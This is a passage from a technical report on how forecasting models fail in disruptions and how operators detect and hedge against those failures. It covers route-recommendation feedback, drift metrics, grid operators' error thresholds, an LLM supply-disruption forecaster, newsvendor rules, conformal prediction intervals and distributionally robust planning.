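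*Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (Toso, Frasca and Kibangou, 2023) modelled live updates on two roads and proved that traffic always settles. Drivers in this model respond continuously to current conditions, whereas those in the landslide example all respond to yesterday's. But average trips could still become longer when many drivers used the app and followed it closely. Some traffic could also get stuck at the start, although the two roads together had enough capacity for everyone. The app compared travel times on the roads but left out the queue to enter them.

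A routing program can spread drivers out with a fairly simple change. *Gridlock Models with the IBM Mega Traffic Simulator* (2024) describes adding a penalty to a road each time the program assigns a trip to it, which cut average trip times on a simulated grid by a few per cent. But *Selective-Rerouter* (2026) reports that, in a simulation of 8,000 vehicles in the Taiwanese city of Tainan, diverting vehicles from too far upstream of a bottleneck created new congestion elsewhere.

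*The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes Google's six-month test of this idea in ten large US cities. On alternate days, Google Maps steered drivers away from about 100 congested road segments in each city if another route took about as long. This changed the recommended route for fewer than 2% of trips. Speeds rose by about 2% on the targeted segments. Across all the roads whose traffic changed, including those that took the extra cars, speeds rose by 0.35%, which saves about six seconds on a 30-minute drive.

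The alternating days make this good evidence that ordinary route advice had concentrated traffic more than necessary. But the experiment dealt with everyday congestion, and a closure would force far more than 2% of drivers onto new routes. Crowds leaving a stadium are a closer comparison, since thousands of people set off at once. Google and Seattle's transportation department used simulations to plan routes for these crowds, and Google Research's *Simulations illuminate the path to post-event traffic flow* (2023) reports that the plan shortened trips by seven minutes on average. However, planners know the date of a match early enough to run simulations.

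### When does retraining settle?

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave a general theory of "performative" forecasts, which change the outcomes they predict, and used traffic as one example. If drivers avoid a road because a jam is forecast there, the jam may not happen. A forecast of a shortage can cause one by prompting buyers to stock up.

Suppose an app publishes a forecast of f minutes for a detour, and a higher forecast deters some drivers, so that

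actual time = 90 − 0.5f.

A forecast of 60 minutes comes true. If the app starts at 40 and uses each actual time as its next forecast, it publishes 40, 70, 55 and 62.5, gradually approaching 60. If drivers react three times as strongly, so that a forecast of f minutes leads to an actual time of 150 − 1.5f, a forecast of 60 still comes true. But an app that starts at 50 then publishes 75, 37.5 and 93.75, moving further from 60 each time.

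When a model forecasts a single number and is trained on squared error, retraining settles on a stable forecast if each extra minute in the forecast changes the actual time by less than a minute. Perdomo and colleagues' general condition is ε < γ/β, where ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ is the minimum curvature of the error measure, and β limits how fast its slope can change. Sometimes no stable forecast exists. If drivers jam a detour whenever the app calls it clear and avoid it whenever the app calls it jammed, retraining will keep alternating between these two forecasts, both of them wrong.

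Keeping older data can help here too. In the example with the stronger reaction, an app that averages its last forecast with the latest actual time would publish forecasts of 50, 62.5, 59.4 and 60.2. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining settles in a wider class of problems if it also uses data from earlier rounds. The original theory excludes most neural networks because their error lacks the required curvature, but *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) gives conditions under which retraining them also settles.

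All of these results assume that people always respond to the same forecast in the same way, but in a disruption they may not. A commuter who normally ignores a five-minute saving might take any open road during an evacuation, so advice that had been stable for years could start to cause swings in traffic.

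## How can operators tell that a model has stopped working?

A forecast that is badly wrong can look much like any other. PJM's forecast of 121,723 MW for December 24, 2022 was an ordinary winter peak, and staff could not tell from the number alone that it was more than 9,000 MW too low. To catch such a failure, operators have to monitor something besides the forecast. They can watch the model's inputs, such as the predicted temperature, its errors once actual demand is known, and consequences such as stockouts, late deliveries and shrinking reserves.

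A model's inputs give the earliest warning because some of them, such as tomorrow's weather forecast, are available before any error occurs. However, a model can handle unusual inputs well and still make large errors when every input looks normal. Prediction errors are direct evidence of failure, but operators can measure them only after acting on the prediction. The operational problems that follow show whether an error mattered, though many such problems have other causes.

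### Watching the inputs

The simplest check compares each input with the range in the training data. It would probably have flagged December 23, 2022 at PJM, because the training data included no comparable cold and weather forecasters had been predicting severe cold for over a week. The check also has to cover changes and combinations, such as a steep temperature drop or a freezing holiday, because each value may be normal by itself. *Operationalizing Uncertainty* (Campbell, 2026) describes a tool that MISO's operators have for finding similar past days. If the most similar day is 15 degrees warmer than tomorrow's forecast, the load model is extrapolating.

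Other checks compare recent data as a whole with older data. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the average distance that the values in one dataset would have to move to match the other. With two samples of equal size, an analyst sorts both, pairs them in order and averages the gaps. Suppose a café sold 180, 200 and 220 lunches on three days last month, and 60, 80 and 100 on three days this month. Each value has fallen by 120, so the distance is 120 lunches. The general formula is

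W₁ = ∫₀¹ |F⁻¹(u) − G⁻¹(u)| du,

where F⁻¹(u) is the value that a share u of the first dataset falls below, and G⁻¹(u) is the same for the second.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the shares of the two datasets that lie at or below any given value:

KS = max |F(x) − G(x)| over all x.

All of this month's sales are at or below 100 lunches and none of last month's are, so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is 1, its maximum. If sales fell further, to 10, 30 and 50, the statistic would stay at 1, but the Wasserstein distance would rise to 170.

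Neither measure detects a short storm well. Suppose an operator compares the last 30 days of temperatures with a normal month, and two of those days were 40°F colder than usual. Those two days can change the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic by at most 2/30, or about 0.07, and the Wasserstein distance by less than 3°F. One January can easily differ from another by that much.

Input checks also miss concept drift, because the inputs still look familiar.

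### Severe shifts that did no harm

Even when a distance measure detects a real change, its size may be a poor guide to the damage. *Severe but Harmless* tested this on data from 1,248 road sensors in California. Two of its three datasets contain traffic speeds, from Los Angeles and the Bay Area, and the third contains vehicle counts from San Diego.

The researchers created three shifts in each dataset: from weekdays to weekends, from rush hours to other hours, and from one group of sensors to sensors in another area. They then measured how the errors of two foundation models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5, changed without further training.

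| Dataset | Shift | Wasserstein-1 distance | Change in Chronos-2's error | Change in TimesFM's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | Weekends | 4.3 | −1.5% | −4.5% |
| Los Angeles | Outside rush hours | 6.8 | −28.3% | −35.5% |
| Los Angeles | Other sensors | 5.5 | +18.7% | +20.6% |
| Bay Area | Weekends | 4.2 | −51.4% | −48.1% |
| Bay Area | Outside rush hours | 7.4 | −52.9% | −54.7% |
| Bay Area | Other sensors | 3.5 | −19.9% | −20.1% |
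| San Diego | Weekends | 55.1 | +28.6% | +8.4% |
| San Diego | Outside rush hours | 142.2 | −33.7% | −35.2% |
| San Diego | Other sensors | 92.6 | −26.1% | −25.7% |

The distances are in miles per hour for the first two datasets and vehicles per 15 minutes for San Diego, so they are comparable only within a dataset.

In seven of the nine settings, neither model's error rose. The shift out of rush hour had the largest distance in every dataset, yet both models' errors fell after it. The worst result, a 29% rise in Chronos-2's error, came on San Diego weekends, which had the smallest distance in that dataset. Across the nine settings, the rank correlation between distance and change in error was −0.47. With so few settings, that could easily be chance (p = 0.20), so the study doesn't show that mild shifts are more dangerous. Still, a monitor that ranked these shifts by distance would have directed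 staff to the wrong ones. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic and the difference in means did no better.

Whether a result counts as harmless depends partly on how the error is measured. Fewer cars use the road outside rush hour, so errors counted in vehicles tend to be smaller then. In San Diego, Chronos-2's average error fell by a third in vehicles but rose by 63% in relative terms. One of the seven harmless results, for the other sensors in San Diego, also reversed when the researchers grouped the sensors differently.

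### Why a change of level can leave the error unchanged

Part of the explanation is that both models rescale their input. In simplified form, such a model takes the recent history x, subtracts its mean m, divides by its standard deviation s, makes a forecast with a network g, and then reverses the rescaling:

f(x) = s · g((x − m) / s) + m.

Suppose every value in the history rises by b. The mean m also rises by b and the standard deviation s stays the same, so (x − m)/s doesn't change and neither does the network's output. The final forecast is therefore exactly b higher. If the actual values also rise by b, the error doesn't change. But the Wasserstein distance between the old and new data is |b|, which can be arbitrarily large.

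Multiplying all the values by a positive number a likewise multiplies the forecast by a, and combining this with adding b gives f(ax + b) = a·f(x) + b. If traffic halves everywhere, the error, measured in vehicles, halves too. When the researchers tested the released models, doubling a stretch of real data exactly doubled Chronos-2's forecast, and adding 1,000 to every value changed its error by only 0.78%, which they attribute to rounding.

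The proof assumes that the history and the outcome have both changed. On the first morning of a lockdown, the history still shows normal demand and only the outcome has dropped, so rescaling offers no protection until the history fills with lockdown days.

The same condition might explain the failure on San Diego weekends. Each forecast there used 512 readings, or a little over five days, so Saturday forecasts were based almost entirely on weekdays, while Sunday forecasts also used Saturday's readings. Chronos-2's error was 67% higher on Saturdays than on weekdays, but only 2% higher on Sundays. Shorter histories didn't help, but a history of two or three weeks would test this explanation better.

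They also tried to repair the weekend forecasts with test-time adaptation, adding a small set of weights to Chronos-2 that adjusted to each new stretch of history. They had predicted that this would remove at least 10% of the added error. The adapter reduced the loss it was trained to minimize by 13.1% on weekdays but increased it by 8.3% on weekends, where the average error rose from 26.1 to 27.8 vehicles per 15 minutes. A plain historical average had an error of 21.6, lower than either foundation model's.

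Networks trained on the local data did well only if that data included weekends. With equal amounts of training data, one such network had an error of 15.4 when the sample included weekends and 29.3 when it contained only weekdays. An operator might therefore learn more by checking whether the training data include today's conditions than by measuring how far today's numbers have moved.

The evidence comes from two models and one kind of data, and an ordinary weekend is not much of a disruption. TimesFM's 8% rise on San Diego weekends could also be due to chance. In earlier work cited in the study, Wasserstein distance had a correlation above 0.60 with foundation models' errors across entirely separate datasets. The measure may therefore still help an operator decide whether a model suits a new region.

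### Watching the errors

A limit on each day's error catches large misses. A cumulative-sum chart also catches smaller ones that persist. Let z be today's error divided by the standard deviation of the model's normal errors, and positive when demand exceeds the forecast. The chart keeps a running score,

S = max(0, previous S + z − 0.5),

and raises an alarm when S exceeds 5. Subtracting 0.5 each day pulls the score back towards zero in normal times. The score can't fall below zero, so a good month can't offset a later failure. A second chart that uses −z catches forecasts that are too high.

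A steady error of 3 standard deviations takes the score to 2.5, then 5, then 7.5, so the alarm comes on the third day. A steady error of 1 standard deviation adds only 0.5 a day, so the alarm comes on the eleventh. That is soon enough to help in a lockdown but too late for a two-day storm. If PJM's normal errors had a standard deviation of 2%, for example, its forecast errors of 6.6% and 7.2% during Elliott would have taken the score to 2.8 and then 5.9. The alarm would have come after the peak on December 24, when the worst was over.

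Outcomes can also arrive late. A retailer that forecasts six weeks ahead needs six weeks to learn how wrong today's forecast is. It can look for trouble sooner by checking the same model's forecasts for the next day, which may rely on the same broken pattern. ERCOT publishes its average error each month for forecasts made three hours, six hours and a day ahead. Some errors, such as those hidden by censored demand, never become visible.

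The more forecasts an operator monitors, the more false alarms it gets. If daily errors are independent and normally distributed, a chart with these settings gives a false alarm about once every 940 days. A retailer with a chart for each of 10,000 products would get about 11 a day. Raising the alarm level from 5 to 10 would reduce that to one every two weeks across all the products, but a steady error of 3 standard deviations would then go unnoticed until the fifth day.

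When a disruption affects many products at once, averaging forecast errors across products often works better than checking each product separately. Suppose demand for each of 100 products exceeds its forecast by half a standard deviation. No single error stands out, but the average of 100 independent errors has a standard deviation only a tenth as large, so the shift is five standard deviations from zero and obvious on the first day. Real errors aren't independent, since rain affects many products together, so the retailer would have to use its own past data to decide how large an average error should trigger an alarm.

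After an alarm, staff still have to work out what went wrong. ERCOT runs a monthly "backcast", in which it reruns its current models with the actual weather, to help separate errors in the weather forecast from errors in the load model. Suppose the forecast was 60,000 MW, the actual load was 66,000 MW, and the rerun gives 64,000 MW. The weather forecast then accounts for 4,000 MW of the error and the load model for the other 2,000 MW. ERCOT also publishes the forecasts from all its models and marks the one in use, so anyone can check whether another would have been more accurate.

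A backcast can make a load model look faulty when the error came from something the model had no information about. After Winter Storm Fern in January 2026, ERCOT (2026) estimated that large customers had reduced their demand by almost 9,000 MW, mostly at oil and gas sites and cryptocurrency mines. Without these reductions, the Monday morning peak would have been about 84,600 MW, roughly 12% above the actual peak. A load model that got the weather and household demand exactly right could still have missed these reductions.

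### Watching the consequences

Stockouts reveal forecast errors that do not show up in sales data. A count of empty shelves at 3 p.m. can show that a forecast was too low, even if recorded sales matched it. Late deliveries can similarly reveal a bad travel-time model before anyone has compared its predictions with the drivers' records.

A safety margin can hide a failing model. A shop with a week's spare stock might run for a month on forecasts that are 20% too low before a shelf is empty, and by then it will need a large order at short notice. Operators who count only shortages also learn little about forecasts that are too high, because those lead to waste and idle plants instead.

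Forecast errors and reserve shortages can be only loosely connected, as PJM's records for July 2026 show. *System Operations Report* (Smoker and Kimmel, 2026) lists seven days on which the day-ahead forecast of the daily peak was off by more than 3%, and five on which reserves ran short for part of the day. Only July 8 and July 15 are on both lists. On July 15 the load forecast was too high, and PJM blamed the shortage on exports and a lack of generation. Most of the other shortages followed power-plant failures or a rapid loss of solar output, including about 2,400 MW in 25 minutes on July 5. An operator who watched only load forecasts or only shortages would have missed most instances of the other problem.

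Grid operators can also predict a shortage by comparing forecast load with available generating capacity. On the morning of June 11, 2026, ISO New England expected a peak of 21,500 MW and a surplus of 65 MW. Before noon, several generators failed, and staff raised the forecast to 22,150 MW because heat and humidity were rising. They started two more generators and declared an alert at noon. The July *System & Market Operations Report* (George, 2026) lists the actual peak as 21,145 MW, which was closer to the first forecast than to the revised one. The alert was still reasonable, because generators had failed and the morning's surplus was tiny.

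### Thresholds that grid operators publish

Several grid operators publish the limits they use. Some of these limits apply to past errors and others to errors that may lie ahead.

| Operator | What it watches | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| PJM | Day-ahead error at the daily peak | Staff give a cause for each day above 3% |
| ISO New England | MAPE for the month, on three measures | Goals of 2.0%, 1.8% and 1.8% |
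| ISO New England | Balance between forecasts that are too high and too low | 50% each, within 5 percentage points |
| ERCOT | Average day-ahead error in net load (load minus wind and solar) | 4,000 MW |
| ERCOT | Possible shortfall in the load forecast, two days ahead | Medium from 1,500 MW, high above 3,000 MW |
| MISO | Uncertainty about the next day | Low, medium or high risk, with cover for 90%, 95% or 99% of outcomes |

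PJM's limit identifies individual days that a monthly average would hide. In January 2026, its average error at the daily peak was only 1.87%, but *System Operations Report* (Smith and Kimmel, 2026) lists forecasts that were 7.65% too high on January 27 and 5.41% too high on January 28, when the weather was much warmer than predicted. The January 27 error was larger in percentage terms than PJM's miss on December 24, 2022, though in the safer direction. On January 20, demand was lower than forecast despite colder weather, which suggests an error in the load model rather than in the temperature forecast. Some ordinary months also have several days over the limit. RTO Insider's *PJM Operating Committee Briefs* (2025) counts five in May 2025.

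Monthly goals are better suited to slow deterioration. ISO New England met two of its three accuracy goals in January 2026 (George, 2026, February *System & Market Operations Report*), and its forecasts of the daily peak were off by just 1.40% on average over nine very cold days at the end of the month. Its check on the balance of errors, which uses the share of hours when load exceeds the forecast, would not catch a short storm. If load exceeded the forecast in all 48 hours of a two-day storm and in half of the month's other hours, the share would be 53%, well within the limit. ERCOT's 4,000 MW goal is also for an average (*Monthly Operational Overview January 2026*, 2026). Great Britain's operator also reports a monthly figure, which was 813 MW for July 2026 (NESO, 2026).

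The last two rows of the table are forward-looking. ERCOT publishes its *Forecast Variability Report* (2026) every weekday, rating how far load, wind and solar might differ from their forecasts two days later. For July 23, 2026, it rated the risk to the load forecast as low and the risk to net load as medium.

MISO trains a model on past forecasts and weather to predict how far the next day might depart from the plan in load, wind, solar, power plants and trade with other grids. The model's risk label determines how much spare generation MISO recommends (Crowson, Billo and colleagues, 2024, *Uncertainty Management Panel*). MISO once based the label on the peak hour but now checks all 24, according to Campbell. On March 16, 2026, the risk was only medium at the 8 p.m. peak but high for much of the day, so MISO labelled the whole day high. Campbell reports that the model performed well in one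 winter storm but doesn't say how often a high label precedes a large error. Because MISO trains both this model and the load forecast on past data, both could be wrong on an unprecedented day.

The Southwest Power Pool set up a team for this work in 2018. According to ESIG's *Utilizing Probabilistic Forecasting at SPP*, the team estimates a range for net load, with an upper limit that net load should stay below 99.5% of the time, and compares that range with what the available plants can supply. If the top of the range exceeds the supply, the team can recommend postponing maintenance or starting plants that take a long time to come online. PJM ran out of time to do either during Elliott. ISO-NE (2026) describes a prototype that uses past weather forecast errors to estimate a similar range for load over the coming week.

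### Testing a model before a disruption

Before relying on a model, an operator can find some of its weaknesses by replaying a past disruption. A fair replay uses only information that staff would have had at the time. The model gets the weather forecast rather than the actual weather, and its training data ends before the event. This is harder to ensure with foundation models, because their pretraining data may include the disruption being replayed.

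Most operators have records of only a few disasters to test a model on. Any operator with a few winters of records can instead remove the ten coldest days from the training data and test the model on them. This shows how well the model extrapolates, at least to conditions slightly colder than those it was trained on.

Scoring a model separately under each operating condition takes even less effort, since it needs no new data. It revealed the large errors at the edge of a traffic jam that good averages had hidden. It can also change which model looks best. In *Severe but Harmless*, Chronos-2 ranked second of six models on San Diego weekdays and fifth on weekends.

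Zhao and colleagues proposed scenario-based stress tests for events that haven't happened. The tester starts with a real record and applies what they call a failure operator, a rule that changes the data in a specified way. For a load forecast, the rule might add a surge in demand of a chosen size, start time and duration. The tester then increases the surge step by step to find where the model breaks down. For example, a model's forecast might stay within 3% of actual load for a surge of 5% but be 8% too low for a surge of 15%. A grid operator could compare that 8% shortfall directly with its reserves.

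The proposal calls for four families of test:

- a temporary event in one series, such as a surge in demand
- a breakdown in the relation between several series that each look normal
- a lasting change combined with missing data
- a fault that spreads from one part of a system to another

It also proposes varying real changes and faulty sensors independently, since a model may handle either a cold snap or a dead thermometer but not both at once. Scores would include the time a model takes to recover and the time it spends beyond a safe limit.

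Zhao and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that larger foundation models will solve the problem because they will have trained on enough past disasters. The researchers reply that the next disaster may be unlike any of those. The second is that developers could tune their models to the published tests, so the researchers suggest keeping some combinations of settings secret. The third is that invented disasters are less realistic than real ones. The researchers answer that real disasters are too scarce, and that a realistic structure matters more in a test than a historical origin.

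Simulated tests are least reliable for unprecedented weather. To simulate record cold, the tester has to decide how much demand rises with each degree of cooling. If the tester assumes 2 MW per degree and the true figure is 3 MW, a model that makes the same mistake will pass. The tests should be more reliable for problems that the tester can specify fully, such as a late cold front, a missing data feed or a holiday adjustment applied twice, as happened at ERCOT before Winter Storm Elliott.

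### Predicting the disruption itself

Weather services give grid operators days of notice, but retailers and manufacturers have no equivalent warning of strikes, export bans and factory closures. In *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning*, Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) trained a language model to provide such warnings from the news. Each forecast covered one of 25 countries or 88 types of product. The model received recent news articles and the latest values of a supply disruption index, then estimated the probability that the index would rise the following month by more than one standard deviation of its usual monthly change.

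The researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, on 4,972 questions from January 2022 to September 2025, rewarding it for giving high probabilities to what happened. They tested it on 452 questions from the following four months. Their main measure was the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the jump happened and 0 if it didn't.

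| Forecaster | Brier score | Share of its top 10% of warnings that came true |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 0.079 | 35% |
| Same probability every time, from past frequency | 0.095 | – |
| GPT-5 | 0.120 | 9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B before training | 0.143 | 13% |

Without special training, both language models did worse than a forecaster that ignored the news and gave the same probability every time. Their probabilities tended not to match how often jumps occurred, and training corrected much of the mismatch.

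The trained model's warnings are useful but unreliable. Based on the percentages, about 16 of its 46 strongest warnings came true, compared with about 5 if the warnings had been issued at random. The test period contained about 47 jumps, so the strongest warnings missed roughly 31 of them. The warnings may be accurate enough to justify calling a supplier, but a firm that placed a large extra order after each one would be wrong about two times in three.

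It is also unclear how much the news contributed. The model received the current and previous values of the index, and Turtel and colleagues didn't compare it with a simple statistical model that used only those values. Such a model might do well if, say, the index tends to rebound after a sharp fall. The 452 questions cover only four months, when the same shocks probably hit many countries and products, so they amount to fewer than 452 independent tests. The researchers also left out the years before 2022 to avoid the extreme swings of the pandemic, so the results are weak evidence of how the model would perform in a disruption on that scale.

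## How can a decision be protected against a wrong forecast?

Operators can protect a decision against forecast errors, which they can't eliminate, by choosing a plan that costs less when the forecast is wrong. If a shortage costs much more than a surplus, a warning can be worth acting on even if it comes true only about one time in three.

### The newsvendor rule

The simplest such plan takes its name from a newspaper seller who must decide each morning how many copies to buy. Suppose a shop loses $4 on each unit that a customer wants and can't buy, and $1 on each unit left over. One more unit is worth stocking as long as

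4 × P(demand > stock) > 1 × P(demand ≤ stock).

The two sides are equal when demand has an 80% chance of being no higher than the stock. In general, the shop should cover demand with probability

shortage cost / (shortage cost + surplus cost).

If the forecast is a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, the shop should order about 108 units. Its expected cost is then about $14, compared with $20 if it orders 100.

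If average demand shifts to 150 and the forecast doesn't change, the expected cost of ordering 108 rises to about $166, while a shop with a correct forecast would still pay only $14. The 8-unit margin was the right size for ordinary noise, but it covers less than a fifth of the shift.

The shop can adjust its order for a possible shift in demand if it can estimate the probability. A 5% chance that average demand jumps to 150 raises the best order only from 108 to 110. A 35% chance, about the success rate of the best supply-disruption warnings from the trained language model, raises it to 148. Ordering 148 instead of 108 then cuts the expected cost from $67 to $39. With these costs, stocking for the jump starts to pay when the probability reaches about 20%. If each missed sale cost $99 instead of $4, a probability of 1% would be enough.

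The rule depends on the upper part of the demand distribution, which censored sales records don't show. A shop that has never stocked more than 100 units and sells out on 30% of days can't tell whether the 80th percentile of demand is 105 or 160. *The Data-Driven Censored Newsvendor Problem* (2024) points out that even unlimited sales data would not reveal it.

### Safety stock and power reserves

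Safety stock is the amount a business holds beyond its forecast. If deliveries take L weeks and the weekly errors are independent, the usual formula is

safety stock = z × σ × √L,

where σ is the standard deviation of one week's error and z depends on the chosen probability of not running out. In the shop's case z is 0.84, so a four-week lead time calls for about 17 units. The square root is there because independent errors partly cancel out. In a disruption they often all go the same way. If demand exceeds the forecast by 10 units in each of the four weeks, the shop needs 40 extra units, more than twice its safety stock.

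*Safety stock calculation with heteroscedastic, autocorrelated and heavy-tailed forecast errors* (2026) describes a method that sets each item's safety stock from that item's past forecast errors. The method reduced average peak inventory by 19.1%, though stockouts became slightly more frequent. Items whose errors had changed since the calibration period appear to have caused about 35% of the stockouts, so even safety stock fitted to each item can become outdated.

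Grid operators hold reserves for the same reason. They aim to cover a much higher share of outcomes because a blackout costs far more than an idle plant. If errors in a forecast of 127,000 MW had a standard deviation of 2%, a margin of about 6,500 MW would be enough 99.5% of the time. PJM's forecast error during Elliott was about 9,000 MW, and power-plant failures used up about twice that much capacity in addition.

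An operator can also build a margin into the forecast. ERCOT told S&P Global that its "conservative approach" means the day-ahead forecast is usually higher than the actual load. Travis Kavulla of the power producer NRG Energy said that a high forecast tends to result in more plants being committed the day before, whereas a low one can leave out plants that start slowly.

A safety margin built into the forecast is harder to manage than a separate reserve. If one team raises the forecast by 3,000 MW and another adds 3,000 MW of reserves against the same risk, customers pay for both. An analyst who later removes the upward bias to improve the accuracy score may also remove protection that the control room was relying on. ERCOT tended to forecast high, but its forecast still fell 8% short of demand on December 22, 2022.

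### Margins based on recent errors

All these margins require an estimate of how large forecast errors will be. Conformal prediction bases that estimate on the forecaster's past errors, without assuming that they follow a normal distribution. If an analyst sorts the absolute values of 99 past errors from smallest to largest, the 90th can be added to and subtracted from the new forecast to form an interval. The actual value then has a 90% chance of falling inside the interval, provided that the new error is equally likely to take any rank among all 100 errors.

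A disruption breaks that condition, and so do less obvious changes. In *Valid and Efficient Split Conformal Regression for Time Series*, Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026) built 90% intervals around the day-ahead forecasts published by New York's grid operator, using two years of earlier errors to set the width. The intervals averaged 1,017 MW wide and covered 89.5% of 111,010 hours between January 2014 and August 2026, but coverage was 83.3% in 2016 and 93.4% in 2019.

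Coverage over a whole year can be noticeably above or below the target because forecast errors come in runs. *Conformal Coverage of Time Series* (2026) examines intervals extending 549 MW either side of New England's demand forecast, calibrated on one year of hours and tested on another. If each hour's error were independent of the last, coverage in the test year would have a standard error of less than half a percentage point, and such swings would be surprising.

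### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed widening the interval after each miss and narrowing it slightly after each success. Let α be the miss rate the operator wants, such as 0.1, and let aₜ be the working value that sets the width of the next interval. The interval reaches to the (1 − aₜ) quantile of past errors. After each outcome, the update is

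aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + γ (α − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005. A miss then lowers a by 0.0045, so the interval goes from the 90th percentile of past errors to the 90.45th. A success raises a by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel one miss.

The method guarantees that over T forecasts the actual miss rate differs from α by at most

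(max(a₁, 1 − a₁) + γ) / (Tγ).

This holds for any sequence of data, including data from a lockdown or data chosen to cause misses. The proof relies on a falling with each miss. After 23 misses in a row, a is below zero and the interval becomes infinitely wide, so the next outcome must fall inside it.

With a starting value of 0.1 and the same step size, the bound is 181/T. Over a year of hourly forecasts, it guarantees average coverage within about 2 percentage points of 90%. Over a year of daily forecasts, it guarantees only that average coverage is above 40%. Over a 48-hour storm, the bound is greater than 1, so it guarantees nothing.

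A prediction interval can also achieve its intended average coverage even if its misses cluster in storms. A 90% interval may miss 876 hours a year, and missing every hour of a two-day storm accounts for only 48 of them.

Day-ahead forecasting makes the problem worse because feedback arrives late. An operator who prepares tomorrow's forecast at 10 a.m. on the first day of a storm has seen at most ten hours of it. Ten misses would move the interval only to the 94.5th percentile of errors from before the storm. Gibbs and Candès developed the method for cases where each outcome arrives before the next forecast, and left delayed or batched outcomes as an open problem.

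A larger step makes the interval react faster. With γ = 0.05, three misses in a row make the interval infinite, but every ordinary miss also raises the percentile from the 90th to the 94.5th. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) shows that a fixed step keeps the true coverage fluctuating even when the data are perfectly stable. Shrinking the step over time lets the interval settle, but after years of calm the step could be very small when a disruption begins.

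### Tests on electricity demand

Adaptive methods do well on average coverage. In a simulation with an abrupt change in the mean, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) found that coverage fell to between 81% and 84% with fixed calibration but stayed near the 90% target with adaptive conformal inference. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) reports that a method combining several adaptive rules also stayed close to 90% on 15-minute demand data from 153 industrial firms in Ordos, China.

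*Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (Cho and Matteson, 2026) examines shorter periods. It uses three foundation models to forecast electricity demand in New York State with 80% intervals, and measures coverage in every run of 100 consecutive forecasts. The table gives results for one to four steps ahead. The fourth column is the root-mean-square gap between coverage in those runs and 80%.

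| Model | Intervals | Average coverage | Gap in runs of 100 (percentage points) | Median width, relative to the model's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos | Model's own | 76.2% | 8.0 | 1.00 |
| Chronos | Adaptive conformal | 79.5% | 15.4 | 1.36 |
| Chronos | Volatility-corrected | 80.0% | 5.7 | 1.11 |
| Moirai | Model's own | 77.9% | 8.2 | 1.00 |
| Moirai | Adaptive conformal | 80.2% | 15.1 | 1.28 |
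| Moirai | Volatility-corrected | 79.9% | 5.2 | 1.05 |
| TimesFM | Model's own | 72.1% | 10.3 | 1.00 |
| TimesFM | Adaptive conformal | 78.9% | 16.1 | 1.50 |
| TimesFM | Volatility-corrected | 79.1% | 4.8 | 1.19 |

Adaptive conformal inference brought average coverage close to 80%, but its coverage was less steady than that of the models' own intervals. Chance alone would produce a gap of about 4 points in runs of 100, so the observed gap of 15 or 16 points means that the intervals were far too narrow or too wide for long stretches. Cho and Matteson tried other step sizes, and none consistently came close to the volatility-corrected intervals.

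One weakness is that adaptive conformal inference counts misses and ignores their size. An outcome 10 MW outside the interval has the same effect as one 10,000 MW outside. The volatility correction uses the size, through a formula that economists developed for financial markets:

next variance = ω + a × (last error)² + b × last variance.

Here each error is a multiple of the spread that the forecasting model predicted. With ω = 0.1, a = 0.3 and b = 0.6, the variance settles at 1 in normal times. A single error of 5 raises it to 8.2, which makes the next interval almost three times as wide. The wider interval is a much better response to the first bad hour of a storm, but an equal error from a faulty meter would widen it just as much. The correction also can't prevent the first large miss, and Cho and Matteson found that it weakens for forecasts more than four to eight steps ahead.

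An interval can also be too wide for a control room to use in scheduling reserves. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) reports a test of DtACI, a version of the adaptive method that tunes its own step size, on Australian electricity demand from the 1990s. DtACI's intervals covered 93.9% of outcomes, but their average width was infinite because at least one had no limit. They still missed actual demand for six half-hours in a row.

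These tests mostly cover ordinary fluctuations. Weather drives much of the load error in storms, and *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) reports better but still imperfect coverage of extreme temperatures and only a marginal gain for extreme rain and snow. The freeway tests also showed that widening an interval does little when it is centred on the wrong value.

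### Planning for the worst plausible case

Distributionally robust planning accounts for forecast errors before they occur. The planner chooses a set of plausible demand distributions, calculates the expected cost of each possible order under the worst distribution for that order, and picks the order with the lowest worst-case expected cost.

For the shop, the set might contain every normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 and a mean within r units of 100. The table shows how the best order and its expected cost depend on r.

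| r | Order | Expected cost if the mean stays at 100 | Expected cost if the mean rises to 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 108 | $14 | $166 |
| 20 | 114 | $16 | $146 |
| 50 | 130 | $30 | $80 |
| 80 | 148 | $48 | $23 |

A set with r = 20 costs little but gives little protection, because it leaves out the shift that happened. With r = 50, the shop pays $16 more on each normal day and saves $86 on a day with the shift, so the wider set saves money overall only if the shift occurs on at least about one day in six. A shop that faces such a shift once a year would do better to use the wider set only when it has reason to expect one.

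Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, prove a bound with the same trade-off. Roughly, the extra cost of a robust plan after a shift is at most

L × (the part of the shift outside the set) + penalty(r) + terms that don't depend on r,

where L is the most that one unit of change in demand can add to the cost, or $4 in the shop's case. A wider set reduces the first term and increases the penalty. *Decision Making under the Exponential Family* (2024) found the same danger in newsvendor experiments, where very large sets admitted arbitrary distributions and raised costs significantly.

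The shape of the set matters as well as its size. Suppose the shop allows every distribution within an average distance of r units from its forecast, with no upper limit on demand. The worst case then adds 4r dollars to the expected cost of every order, so the best order is still 108, however large r is. Li and colleagues give a similar example in which the robust decision is the same as the ordinary one until r reaches 1.

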